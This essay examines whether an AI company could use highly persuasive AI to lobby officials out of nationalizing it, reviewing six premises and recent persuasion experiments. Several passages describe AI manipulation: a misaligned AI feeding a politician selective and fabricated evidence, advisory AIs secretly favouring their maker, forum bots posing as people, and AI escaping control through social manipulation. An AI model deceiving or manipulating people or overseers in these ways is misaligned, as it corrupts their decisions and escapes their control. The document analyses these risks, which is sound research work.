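# AI persuasion of officials as a company's defence against nationalization

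## The argument that a company could talk its way out of nationalization

Nationalization is a state taking ownership or control of a private company. Governments have nationalized railways and banks, and now that armies and spy agencies use large AI models, people who study AI policy ask whether the companies that build those models might be next. A narrower question is whether such a company, if it had an AI system far more persuasive than any human, could talk officials out of taking it over.

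In one possible scenario, a company has trained a model that finds software flaws faster than any team of specialists, the armed forces have come to depend on it, and the head of government has asked for a takeover plan within six weeks. Perhaps two hundred ministers, aides, government lawyers, intelligence officials and legislative committee chairs have some say in the decision. The company uses its best AI system to lobby all of them at once. The finance ministry gets an estimate of what compensation would cost, with the calculations shown. A general gets an assessment of how many months of work the armed forces would lose if the engineers resigned. One legislator, who cares mostly about jobs at home, gets a quite different paper. The system answers every follow-up question within seconds and tracks which arguments are persuasive. Six weeks later, the government has shelved the plan.

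The scene is invented, but nothing in it is plainly illegal, and lobbyists already do most of it. Whether it could work depends on what the government wants to take, what counts as persuasion, and six linked claims that people who worry about this scenario tend to treat as one.

### What a government would be taking

Strictly speaking, nationalization means a state takes ownership or full command of a company, whether or not the company consents. The British government did this to the country's coal mines in 1947, when a new public board took ownership of almost every pit and the former owners received compensation.

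Soft nationalization is a looser arrangement in which the state controls a company's key decisions through contracts, orders, licences or supervision, while ownership stays private. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay on how Washington might come to control AI companies, uses the term for a wide range of policy levers that can give a government most of what it wants without full ownership. In 2026, for example, the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The company still owned the model, but for a while it did not decide who could use it.

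That episode comes from The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay that treats outright seizure as the extreme end of a continuum. The essay considers it more precise to ask who has custody of a model, who can authorize its release, who has access to it, and who has the final say over its use. American control would probably tighten in stages. The government would first require reports and tests, then attach conditions, such as a say over risky releases or limits on who may use a model. Integration would follow, with classified development work and state-directed computing capacity. Nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. The process could speed up if a model crossed a recognized danger threshold, officials learned of an advance too late, the armed forces could not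 do without the models, or there was a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

As of December 2026 the United States has not taken over an AI company, though politicians have floated the idea. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. In June President Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies, and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. The government has also applied pressure, in the Fable 5 episode and in a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic over military use of the company's models. The two sides have agreed on milder measures. Five companies signed up to voluntary testing with a federal centre for AI standards, and an executive order in June rejected a licensing regime and set up a voluntary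 30-day pathway for companies to give the government access to new models before release. The Cairo Review essay describes this as soft nationalization already under way, with hard nationalization held back for a crisis.

China looks different because Beijing has many ways to influence its private companies, from model registration to the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to own them. A clumsy takeover could also drive away the engineers who make the companies valuable.

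In the United States, a company could defeat a nationalization bill and still lose control of its releases, customers and security rules through a series of government orders. American officials also already have reasons to avoid a direct takeover, which would raise hard questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution. If a company with a very persuasive AI stays private, that alone is therefore little evidence that persuasion worked, because officials might have held back anyway.

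### Persuasion and its near relations

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. Superhuman persuasion means doing this clearly better than the best human advocates. The setting must always be specified, because a system might be superhuman in a ten-minute text chat with a stranger but mediocre at getting a bill through a committee.

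Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. It overlaps with persuasion, since a successful lie to a minister is both.

Bargaining, bribery and threats differ from persuasion because they change the consequences of an official's decision and may leave his beliefs as they were. In a bargain, the company offers the state something, such as a guaranteed share of its computing capacity, if ministers drop the plan. A bribe pays the official personally. In a threat, the company says it will impose a penalty if ministers go ahead. A clever AI could help a company bargain or threaten more skilfully, but the company's leverage would still come from its money or its power to do harm, which large companies had long before AI.

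Researchers who test AI models for safety don't always distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the two together, as a significant shift in opinion through dialogue, especially where the influence is hidden or unfair, and counts a significant shift as success. That is reasonable for a safety test, which needs something to measure, but it means we can't tell from a high score whether the model used good arguments or tricks.

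Two examples put the lines under strain.

Suppose the company's AI system sends a minister a paper in which every sentence is true. The paper covers the cost of compensation, the risk that researchers will leave, and the ground that foreign rivals would gain. The company knows that someone stole a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the spring, but the paper leaves this out. The whole purpose of the takeover plan is to prevent such thefts, and the paper persuades the minister only because she can't take this one into account. The paper is manipulative because the company means to leave her with a false picture. If the omitted fact were minor, or one that her staff could easily look up, the same paper would be ordinary advocacy, since nobody expects a lobbyist to make the other side's case. The apparent source also matters, because an official reads a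 company's brief with some suspicion and may drop that suspicion when the same text arrives as a summary from her AI assistant.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, suggests that AI persuasion will often take this selective form, relying heavily on stressing some evidence and ignoring the rest. In its main example, a busy politician's AI tries to make him distrust a longtime adviser. Hints reach him over a month through his chief of staff, a think-tank report and letters from constituents. When he asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives him the weakest counterarguments. Some of the material in the story is fabricated, and the AI is pursuing its own ends, but the same difficulty would also arise if the AI were working for a company, because the politician never notices that anyone is trying to persuade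 him.

The other example is something any threatened company might say: "If you take us over, half our researchers will leave." If the managers are only passing on what their staff have told them, this is a prediction, and officials can check it by asking the staff. If the managers have lined up jobs abroad and will encourage people to take them, the same words are a threat. The difference depends on who controls the outcome, and officials may have no good way to find that out.

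### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential early version of this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. They include hacking, strategizing, economic productivity and social manipulation, which the AI would use to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. An ability counted as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. In Bostrom's account, the AI itself does the persuading, in pursuit of its own goals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power, just as an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse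 but does not rule over mice.

Later writers considered systems far less persuasive than one that could outdo a civilization. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considers systems more persuasive than 99% of people and warns that their unregulated spread could badly degrade public discussion. It also notes that companies have a commercial reason to avoid models that state obvious falsehoods, because users would stop trusting them, but much less reason to avoid models that persuade.

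On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this could lead to some very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If Altman was right, highly persuasive AI would arrive while governments were still fully in charge and AI was still unremarkable at much else, which is roughly when one would expect a fight over nationalization.

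Altman did not say who would use the persuasion. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen he worried that most of the world might talk to one model, which would subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research organisation Forethought examined how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. They list persuasion, along with weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, among the superhuman capabilities that a few executives or officials might gain exclusive access to. They write little about persuasion itself, though. In a footnote, they mention that someone with extremely potent "superpersuasion" could talk people into granting control of the government, but they leave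 this path out of their analysis without judging how plausible it is. In their own story about a government that tries to break up an AI company, the chief executive turns to force and orders his robots to build an army of tiny drones.

The closest example to the nationalization case in this literature is fictional. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines the US government consolidating AI development under an oversight council, where a company called Apex AI secures three of the nine seats. Later, the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival. The council's economic models predict that this would let China pull ahead and cause the economy to collapse. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers argue that it serves the national interest. The proposal is quietly dropped. The council's systems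 all run on Apex technology and secretly favour Apex, so this is manipulation by the definition above. Apex also doesn't need to ask officials for a hearing, because it already supplies the advice they receive.

A company trying to stay private needs much less than a coup plotter does, because it only has to stop one decision, not win control of anything. Davidson and colleagues note, citing political science research, that blocking or delaying political action is often much easier than starting it. This is a large part of why the idea is worth considering even for people who find AI coups far-fetched.

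### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. **The company's AI persuades better than the best human advocates.** The comparison is with the lobbyists, lawyers and campaigners whom the company could hire anyway. A system that merely matches them saves money and changes little else.

2. **The advantage keeps growing, and it lasts long enough to matter.** A fight over a takeover can run for months or years, and rivals may catch up in that time. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. On that estimate even a lead of a few months could be a large one. The premise also requires that extra skill keeps buying extra persuasion.

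3. **The company can get officials to listen.** Access means that an official, or someone the official relies on, gives the company's case some attention. A perfect brief that nobody opens has no effect.

4. **Officials who know the company's interest still move.** Everyone in the opening scene knows who is sending the papers and what the sender wants.

5. **Enough of the right officials act on it.** A minister may privately come round and still sign the order, and a dozen converts may include nobody whose agreement the takeover needs.

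6. **The state cannot answer in kind.** If the government, or a rival company that would like to see the takeover happen, can put an equally good system in front of the same officials, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

If all six premises hold, the company escapes a takeover that would otherwise have happened, but the argument needs every one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). The premises are not really independent, though, because a system with a huge advantage under premise 1 would probably also be good at winning access, disarming suspicion and picking which officials to approach. Someone who expects an advantage that large may therefore think the argument depends mostly on premise 1, while someone who expects a modest advantage would judge the six premises separately.

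Those who take the danger seriously also disagree about how large an AI's advantage in persuasion has to be. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that modestly superhuman skill may be enough to win over a single leader, since current chatbots already draw some people into intense attachments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead compares the gap to that between an adult and a child. It locates the greatest danger where power is heavily concentrated, as when an AI has only a dictator to win over. It also notes, against the argument, that some people are harder to persuade than others and that every failed attempt risks exposing the plan. This bears on premise 5, because a company that has to approach two hundred officials runs that risk with each of them.

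Most of the scepticism is about premise 4. When Altman said he worried about accidental persuasion, Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists super-persuasion among its risks and notes the money behind persuasion, perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. But it also grants that people often keep their ethical and political beliefs even when they can't think of a counterargument. It suggests the bigger danger may be that society resists AI persuasion so stubbornly that it ignores important new ideas.

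*Levels of superpersuasion* gives the more everyday example of prisons. Inmates have every reason to talk their way out, but they generally can't, even though prison security is imperfect. The guards know exactly what the prisoner wants (premise 4), and in most prisons no single guard can order a release (premise 5). Prisoners have only ordinary human powers of persuasion, though, so someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 will not find the comparison decisive.

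People who think persuasion levels off reject premise 2. They can accept that an AI already persuades better than skilled human advocates and still expect the next ten models to improve very little. Others doubt premise 3 because they expect governments to adopt AI too slowly for it to reach the people who matter. The essay about the politician and his adviser replies that governments are adopting it quickly.

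The same essay considers an objection to premise 6, that other people or other AIs will expose a false case and the truth will win out. Its author doubts this, partly because a second AI would need both a motive to expose the first and the position to do so. Premise 6 may also fail if persuasive AI becomes cheap. Researchers quoted in Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, say that AI that out-persuades experts could consolidate influence among those who are already powerful, or, if it becomes cheap and widely available, could help small charities, public defenders and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents. A government that wanted to take over an AI company could then buy the same help.

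## Whether AI already persuades better than skilled people

Premise 1, that the company's AI persuades better than the best human advocates, has more direct evidence than the other five premises. For several years, researchers have given AI models and people the same persuasive task and compared the results. Recently, they have begun to compare AI with the kind of people a company might hire.

### How a persuasion experiment works

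Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A participant reads a policy statement, for example that the American minimum wage should go up to $15 an hour, and rates their agreement with it, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They have a text conversation with a persuader who argues for one side, then rate the statement again. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of the persuaders or to a comparison group, whose members chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

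The comparison group is needed because people's answers drift even when nobody is arguing with them. Suppose participants who started at around 40 finish at 54 after talking to the AI, while similar participants finish at 41 after an unrelated chat. The AI's persuasive effect is the gap between 54 and 41, or 13 percentage points. If a human persuader in the same experiment has an effect of 8 points, the AI leads by 5 points.

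These figures are averages, so an effect of 13 points could mean that nearly everyone shifted a little, or that most people didn't change their views and a few changed theirs completely. Participants also give the second rating right after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh in their minds.

For a while, studies found AI and people about equally persuasive. In a typical result, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) reports that GPT-4's written messages on divisive American issues rivalled those of human experts, and beat them on some issues. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the studies that had compared AI and people directly and found a negligible difference overall, though results varied a lot from study to study. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*,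 most of that variation was due to the model, the topic, and whether the AI was holding a conversation or writing a single message.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence that AI has since become more persuasive than skilled people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The text conversations had at most ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

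The researchers tested the AI against four groups of people. They first recruited 132 members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To find skilled persuaders, they also ran a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The third group consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers in which they tried to persuade someone.

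Everyone except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
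| Elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. The debaters, the strongest of the four groups, had around two-thirds of that effect. Because some individuals could be much more persuasive than their group's average, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate for any human was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

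The lead also held for 45 of the 49 kinds of participant studied. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to the position and 3.7 among those who started out fairly friendly, though part of that difference may be that people who already agree have less room to move. The AI led by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew a relatively large amount. Officials deciding on a takeover would know far more about it than a well-informed survey participant knows about a policy question, and nobody can tell from these two figures whether the lead would keep shrinking as knowledge increased.

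This is strong evidence for premise 1, within its setting. The human persuaders were good and had money at stake, and they lost to models that any company could rent at the time. But "the best human advocates" includes more than debaters and canvassers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

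In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap, first by improving the humans. They invited 43 of the debaters back and gave each two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

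The debaters did change their style. They wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again. But their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers compared the debaters with the AI inside each experiment, the gap went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an estimate that pools three experiments.)

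The researchers next tested a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater before replying and keep its messages about as short. Without these limits, the AI began replying within a second and wrote almost 300 words per reply, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared; the estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.6.

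Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of factual claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants' ratings also support this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, but lowered their scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood by only about half as much.

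I would expect such a simple account to miss something, and one comparison suggests that it does.

The coached debaters averaged only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed-down AI that made about 12, so they seem to have persuaded more per claim. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, so they can't rule out that something else about fact-heavy conversations persuades people. If the number of claims does matter, it could be because each one adds a little weight, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or because people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

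This matters for a company because its lobbyists can spend a week on a brief and put as many facts into it as the AI would, instead of composing every argument live, fifty words at a time. The experiments didn't allow this. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders down. Much of the AI's measured lead could vanish when the lobbyists have a week to write. In the scenario where two hundred officials all want their follow-up questions answered at once, the lead could be larger than in any experiment, because a human team couldn't answer fast enough.

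Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. When more of their partner's claims were wrong, participants were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. When told to use only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting the theories. So a rule against false claims mainly weakens arguments for false conclusions. Nationalization has real drawbacks, so a company could probably argue against it without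 making false statements, and such a rule would not weaken its case much.

The experiments may even have left out one of AI's advantages. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it, and by not arguing they also stop defending their own view. The topics were mild, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a minister defending a department may be more inclined to argue.

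### Differences between models and the comparison with advertising

A threatened company would use its own model, which may not be the most persuasive one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state college tuition. The main measure was the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, which is closer to a vote than an average on a 100-point scale.

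In the second experiment, from November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. These estimates have wide margins of error, but the order was the same on both topics, and Claude had also ranked first among the previous summer's models.

The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Half the time the researchers simply told the AI to persuade, and half the time they told it to use facts and evidence. GPT-5 gained 20.4 points with the simple instruction and 11.0 with the factual one, a bigger gap than the one between the best and worst models. Claude did slightly better with the factual instruction. Across all the models, asking for facts and evidence brought no gain.

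That result does not fit well with the explanation based on the number of claims. Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for the models' persuasion techniques, and found that citing sources and numbers was not linked to changing people's minds. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. Arguing directly with the participant was linked to smaller shifts, though models may simply argue more with people who are already resisting. The two teams measured different things, since one counted claims and the other rated how prominent sources and numbers were. All of these chatbots also wrote at length, so they may all have supplied more facts than a reader could use. The number of claims remains a good explanation of why AI beat people who were typing by hand, but it is a weaker guide to why one AI beats another or to how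 a company should instruct its own model.

Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with campaign advertising. On immigration, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots in the same experiment raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the video failed to load, so the researchers used a figure from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted figure was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Only the immigration comparison was properly randomized, and a conversation of seven turns takes far more of someone's time than a short video. But a company campaigning publicly against a takeover can use a video to reach people who never agreed to a conversation.

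### From changing minds to changing what people do

Premise 5 depends on officials' actions rather than their private opinions. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, donating money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

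Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the effect. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the headline comparison overstates the result, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound and real donations may work differently. That seems right. The experiment is good evidence that AI's lead extends beyond survey answers, but very weak evidence about decisions that end someone's career.

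*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on AI's influence over what people do. The researchers asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform, under their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organization behind the petition by about 8 pence. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the results don't show whether AI persuades better than people do.

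Surprisingly, how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions seemed to have little to do with how much it changed their actions. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. In both, the versions that most raised support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it. In the second experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest gain in signatures, though that gain was still substantial at 16.2 points. The largest gain, 23.7 points, came from letting the AI choose among several techniques, including getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act and leading them through a series of small commitments. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, a modest link between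 changing opinions and changing actions could have gone unnoticed.

The two effects also showed up in largely different people, with opinions changing mostly among those who had not already supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mostly from those who had. The AI was much less effective at getting opponents to act than at softening their views or mobilizing sympathizers.

A company fighting nationalization needs officials who favour the takeover to reconsider, and officials who already have doubts to act on them, for example by asking for a second legal opinion or holding a bill up in committee. If officials behave at all like petition signers, the AI would get results with the second group, and a brief full of cost estimates would be the wrong way to influence them. That is fairly encouraging for the company, because a few determined officials who were already half on its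 side are often enough to cause a delay, but it is discouraging if the officials who matter most are committed to the plan.

The company also wants many officials to do nothing, and none of these experiments measured whether AI can talk people out of something they were about to do. Doing nothing is easy for a legislator who has not taken a position, but a civil servant with six weeks to write a takeover plan would have to disobey the head of government, which is much harder than giving a signature or a few pence.

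### Outside the experiments

People who accept all of these results still disagree about premise 1. Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, well below the best human persuaders. Linch defines persuasion more broadly than the experiments do, including building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole society takes for granted. Linch also gives more weight to how little visible effect AI persuasion has had in the world than to the experiments. Tadepalli similarly argues that if these models were superhuman persuaders, we should be able to see the results, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results.

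The missing results have another possible explanation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the difficulty is getting someone's attention. If Simon is right, AI could be as good in conversation as the experiments suggest and still change very little, because few people sit down for a 14-minute argument unless someone pays them. Premise 1 could then still be true, and the company's difficulty would lie with premise 3, getting officials to listen.

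One field test supports that reading. As Linch recounts, researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts powered by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. The same model had earlier reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test, in which paid raters judged arguments written in the style of that forum. The forum's users were unpaid and in an ordinary setting, but they had come looking for an argument, so the accounts did not have to win their attention. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. If a company's AI tried that on a minister, it would give the government a reason to nationalize the company.

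The participants in all the experiments were members of the public who had signed up for paid research, not officials. Most had no responsibility for the policies they discussed, no staff to check the claims, and nobody warning them about the persuader's motives.

Nearly all of the evidence is also about text, whereas much lobbying happens in meetings and on the phone. The clearest result for speech comes from *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones at getting borrowers to make overdue payments. When humans took over after six days, they closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called first were still slightly behind on what they owed. Repaying a debt asks more of people than signing a petition, so it isn't clear whether the AI did worse because it was speaking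 or because it was asking for so much. The AI was also older than any of the 2026 models, and voice systems may have improved considerably since. Hackenburg and colleagues mention research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, which suggests that a face and a voice may add less persuasive power than people assume.

Relationships could matter more. The persuaders and participants in these experiments were strangers, whereas a company's chief lobbyist may have known a committee chair for fifteen years. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's lead over strangers may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. An AI that had assisted a minister daily for a year might have some of that trust too, but nobody has tested such an AI against a human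 adviser.

Finally, each experiment matched one persuader with one listener, usually for one short conversation. A serious lobbying campaign lasts for months and involves a team of lawyers, former officials, economists and people who know which amendment could stall a bill. No one has tested AI against a team like that, and in practice no company would have to choose between the two, because it would give the AI to its lobbyists. Testing premise 1 would require comparing lobbyists who have the company's best model with lobbyists who have one that anybody can rent, and no one has run that experiment.

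## Whether persuasion levels off

Suppose the company's AI does persuade better than any lobbyist the company could hire. Premise 2 is that this advantage keeps growing and lasts long enough to matter in a fight that could go on for years. Sceptics reply that persuasion saturates, meaning more skill, information or contact adds little beyond some point.

The claim that persuasion levels off can mean four different things. The company might train a model ten times larger than its last one and find it barely more persuasive. The fiftieth fact in a conversation might persuade less than the fifth. A minister's tenth meeting with the company might sway her less than the first. Or she might never change her mind, however good the company's case, because the takeover is her own policy and her career depends on it.

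If returns diminish with model size, information or repeated contact, each further gain in persuasion takes more effort. Further persuasion would be impossible only if the listener's interests and beliefs set a ceiling on how far they can be persuaded. Even with such a ceiling, larger models could still do better with everyone who hasn't reached it, so we can infer little about one of these claims from evidence about another.

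### Larger models

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of model size, tested single written messages. A journal published it a year later as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. Twenty-four language models wrote 720 messages about ten American policy issues for a survey experiment with 25,982 adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points.

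Larger models were more persuasive. In the researchers' formula, doubling a model's parameter count (how many numbers make up the model) adds about 0.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 14 billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion. The formula adds 1.26 points for every increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the parameter count. But Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

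The larger models' modest advantage seems to have come from more reliably writing messages that were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on these criteria, and after they adjusted for the scores, model size had no detectable effect. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected this kind of persuasion to level off soon, at about 12 points.

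Two years later, AI averaged about 13 in the experiments against debaters and canvassers. Those experiments used conversations and British issues, while the earlier estimate applied only to single messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade, so the later result doesn't refute it. But it does show that a ceiling measured in one format is a poor guide to the ceiling in another. A company whose written briefs had stopped getting more persuasive could offer officials a chatbot instead.

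*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a model's size affects its persuasiveness in conversation. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 British participants. They measured size by compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's main training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. The best models of the time had an effect of about 10.6 points. If that trend continued, a model with ten times their compute would have an effect of about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times their compute about 13.8.

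One check in the study bears directly on premise 2. According to the preprint, the researchers also fitted a curve that could flatten out, and it predicted the results no better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Over the range they tested, in which the largest model had more than ten thousand times the compute of the smallest, persuasion kept growing with size, but each further gain took much more compute. At that rate, doubling the effect from 10.6 to 21.2 points would take nearly five million times the compute.

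Davidson's estimate under premise 2 was that automated research might compress three years of AI progress into four months. If those three years were equivalent to a thousandfold increase in compute, the line implies a gain of less than five points in persuasion. Even that would roughly double the AI's measured lead over elite debaters.

The line may also overstate the largest companies' advantage. Among models that developers had finished training using their own methods, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with only 0.3 more points, and the margin of error easily included zero.

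### Training a model to persuade

A model's persuasiveness depends more on post-training than on its size. Post-training is the work a developer does to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025 that were probably the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

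The researchers then tried their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured that movement. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point opinion shift produced by models whose weights anyone can download. A small model of this kind rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all their methods, the researchers put the largest gain from post-training at 51%.

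For the big companies' finished models, the same method added only 0.6 points on average, to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suspect the gain was small because those models wrote 12 very similar replies, which left little to choose between, so it may not be a sign of saturation. They also think a selector would do better if it could choose among different persuasion strategies as well as different wordings.

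A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay arguing that a modest advantage is enough, suggests a far more powerful version. An AI that could simulate a particular person accurately enough could try hundreds of arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked. The experiments used a cruder version of this method, which could learn from tens of thousands of conversations with agreement measured from 0 to 100. A company has no similar data on ministers, who are few and don't rate their agreement after meetings. It would have to train the AI on the public and hope that what it learned also worked on ministers.

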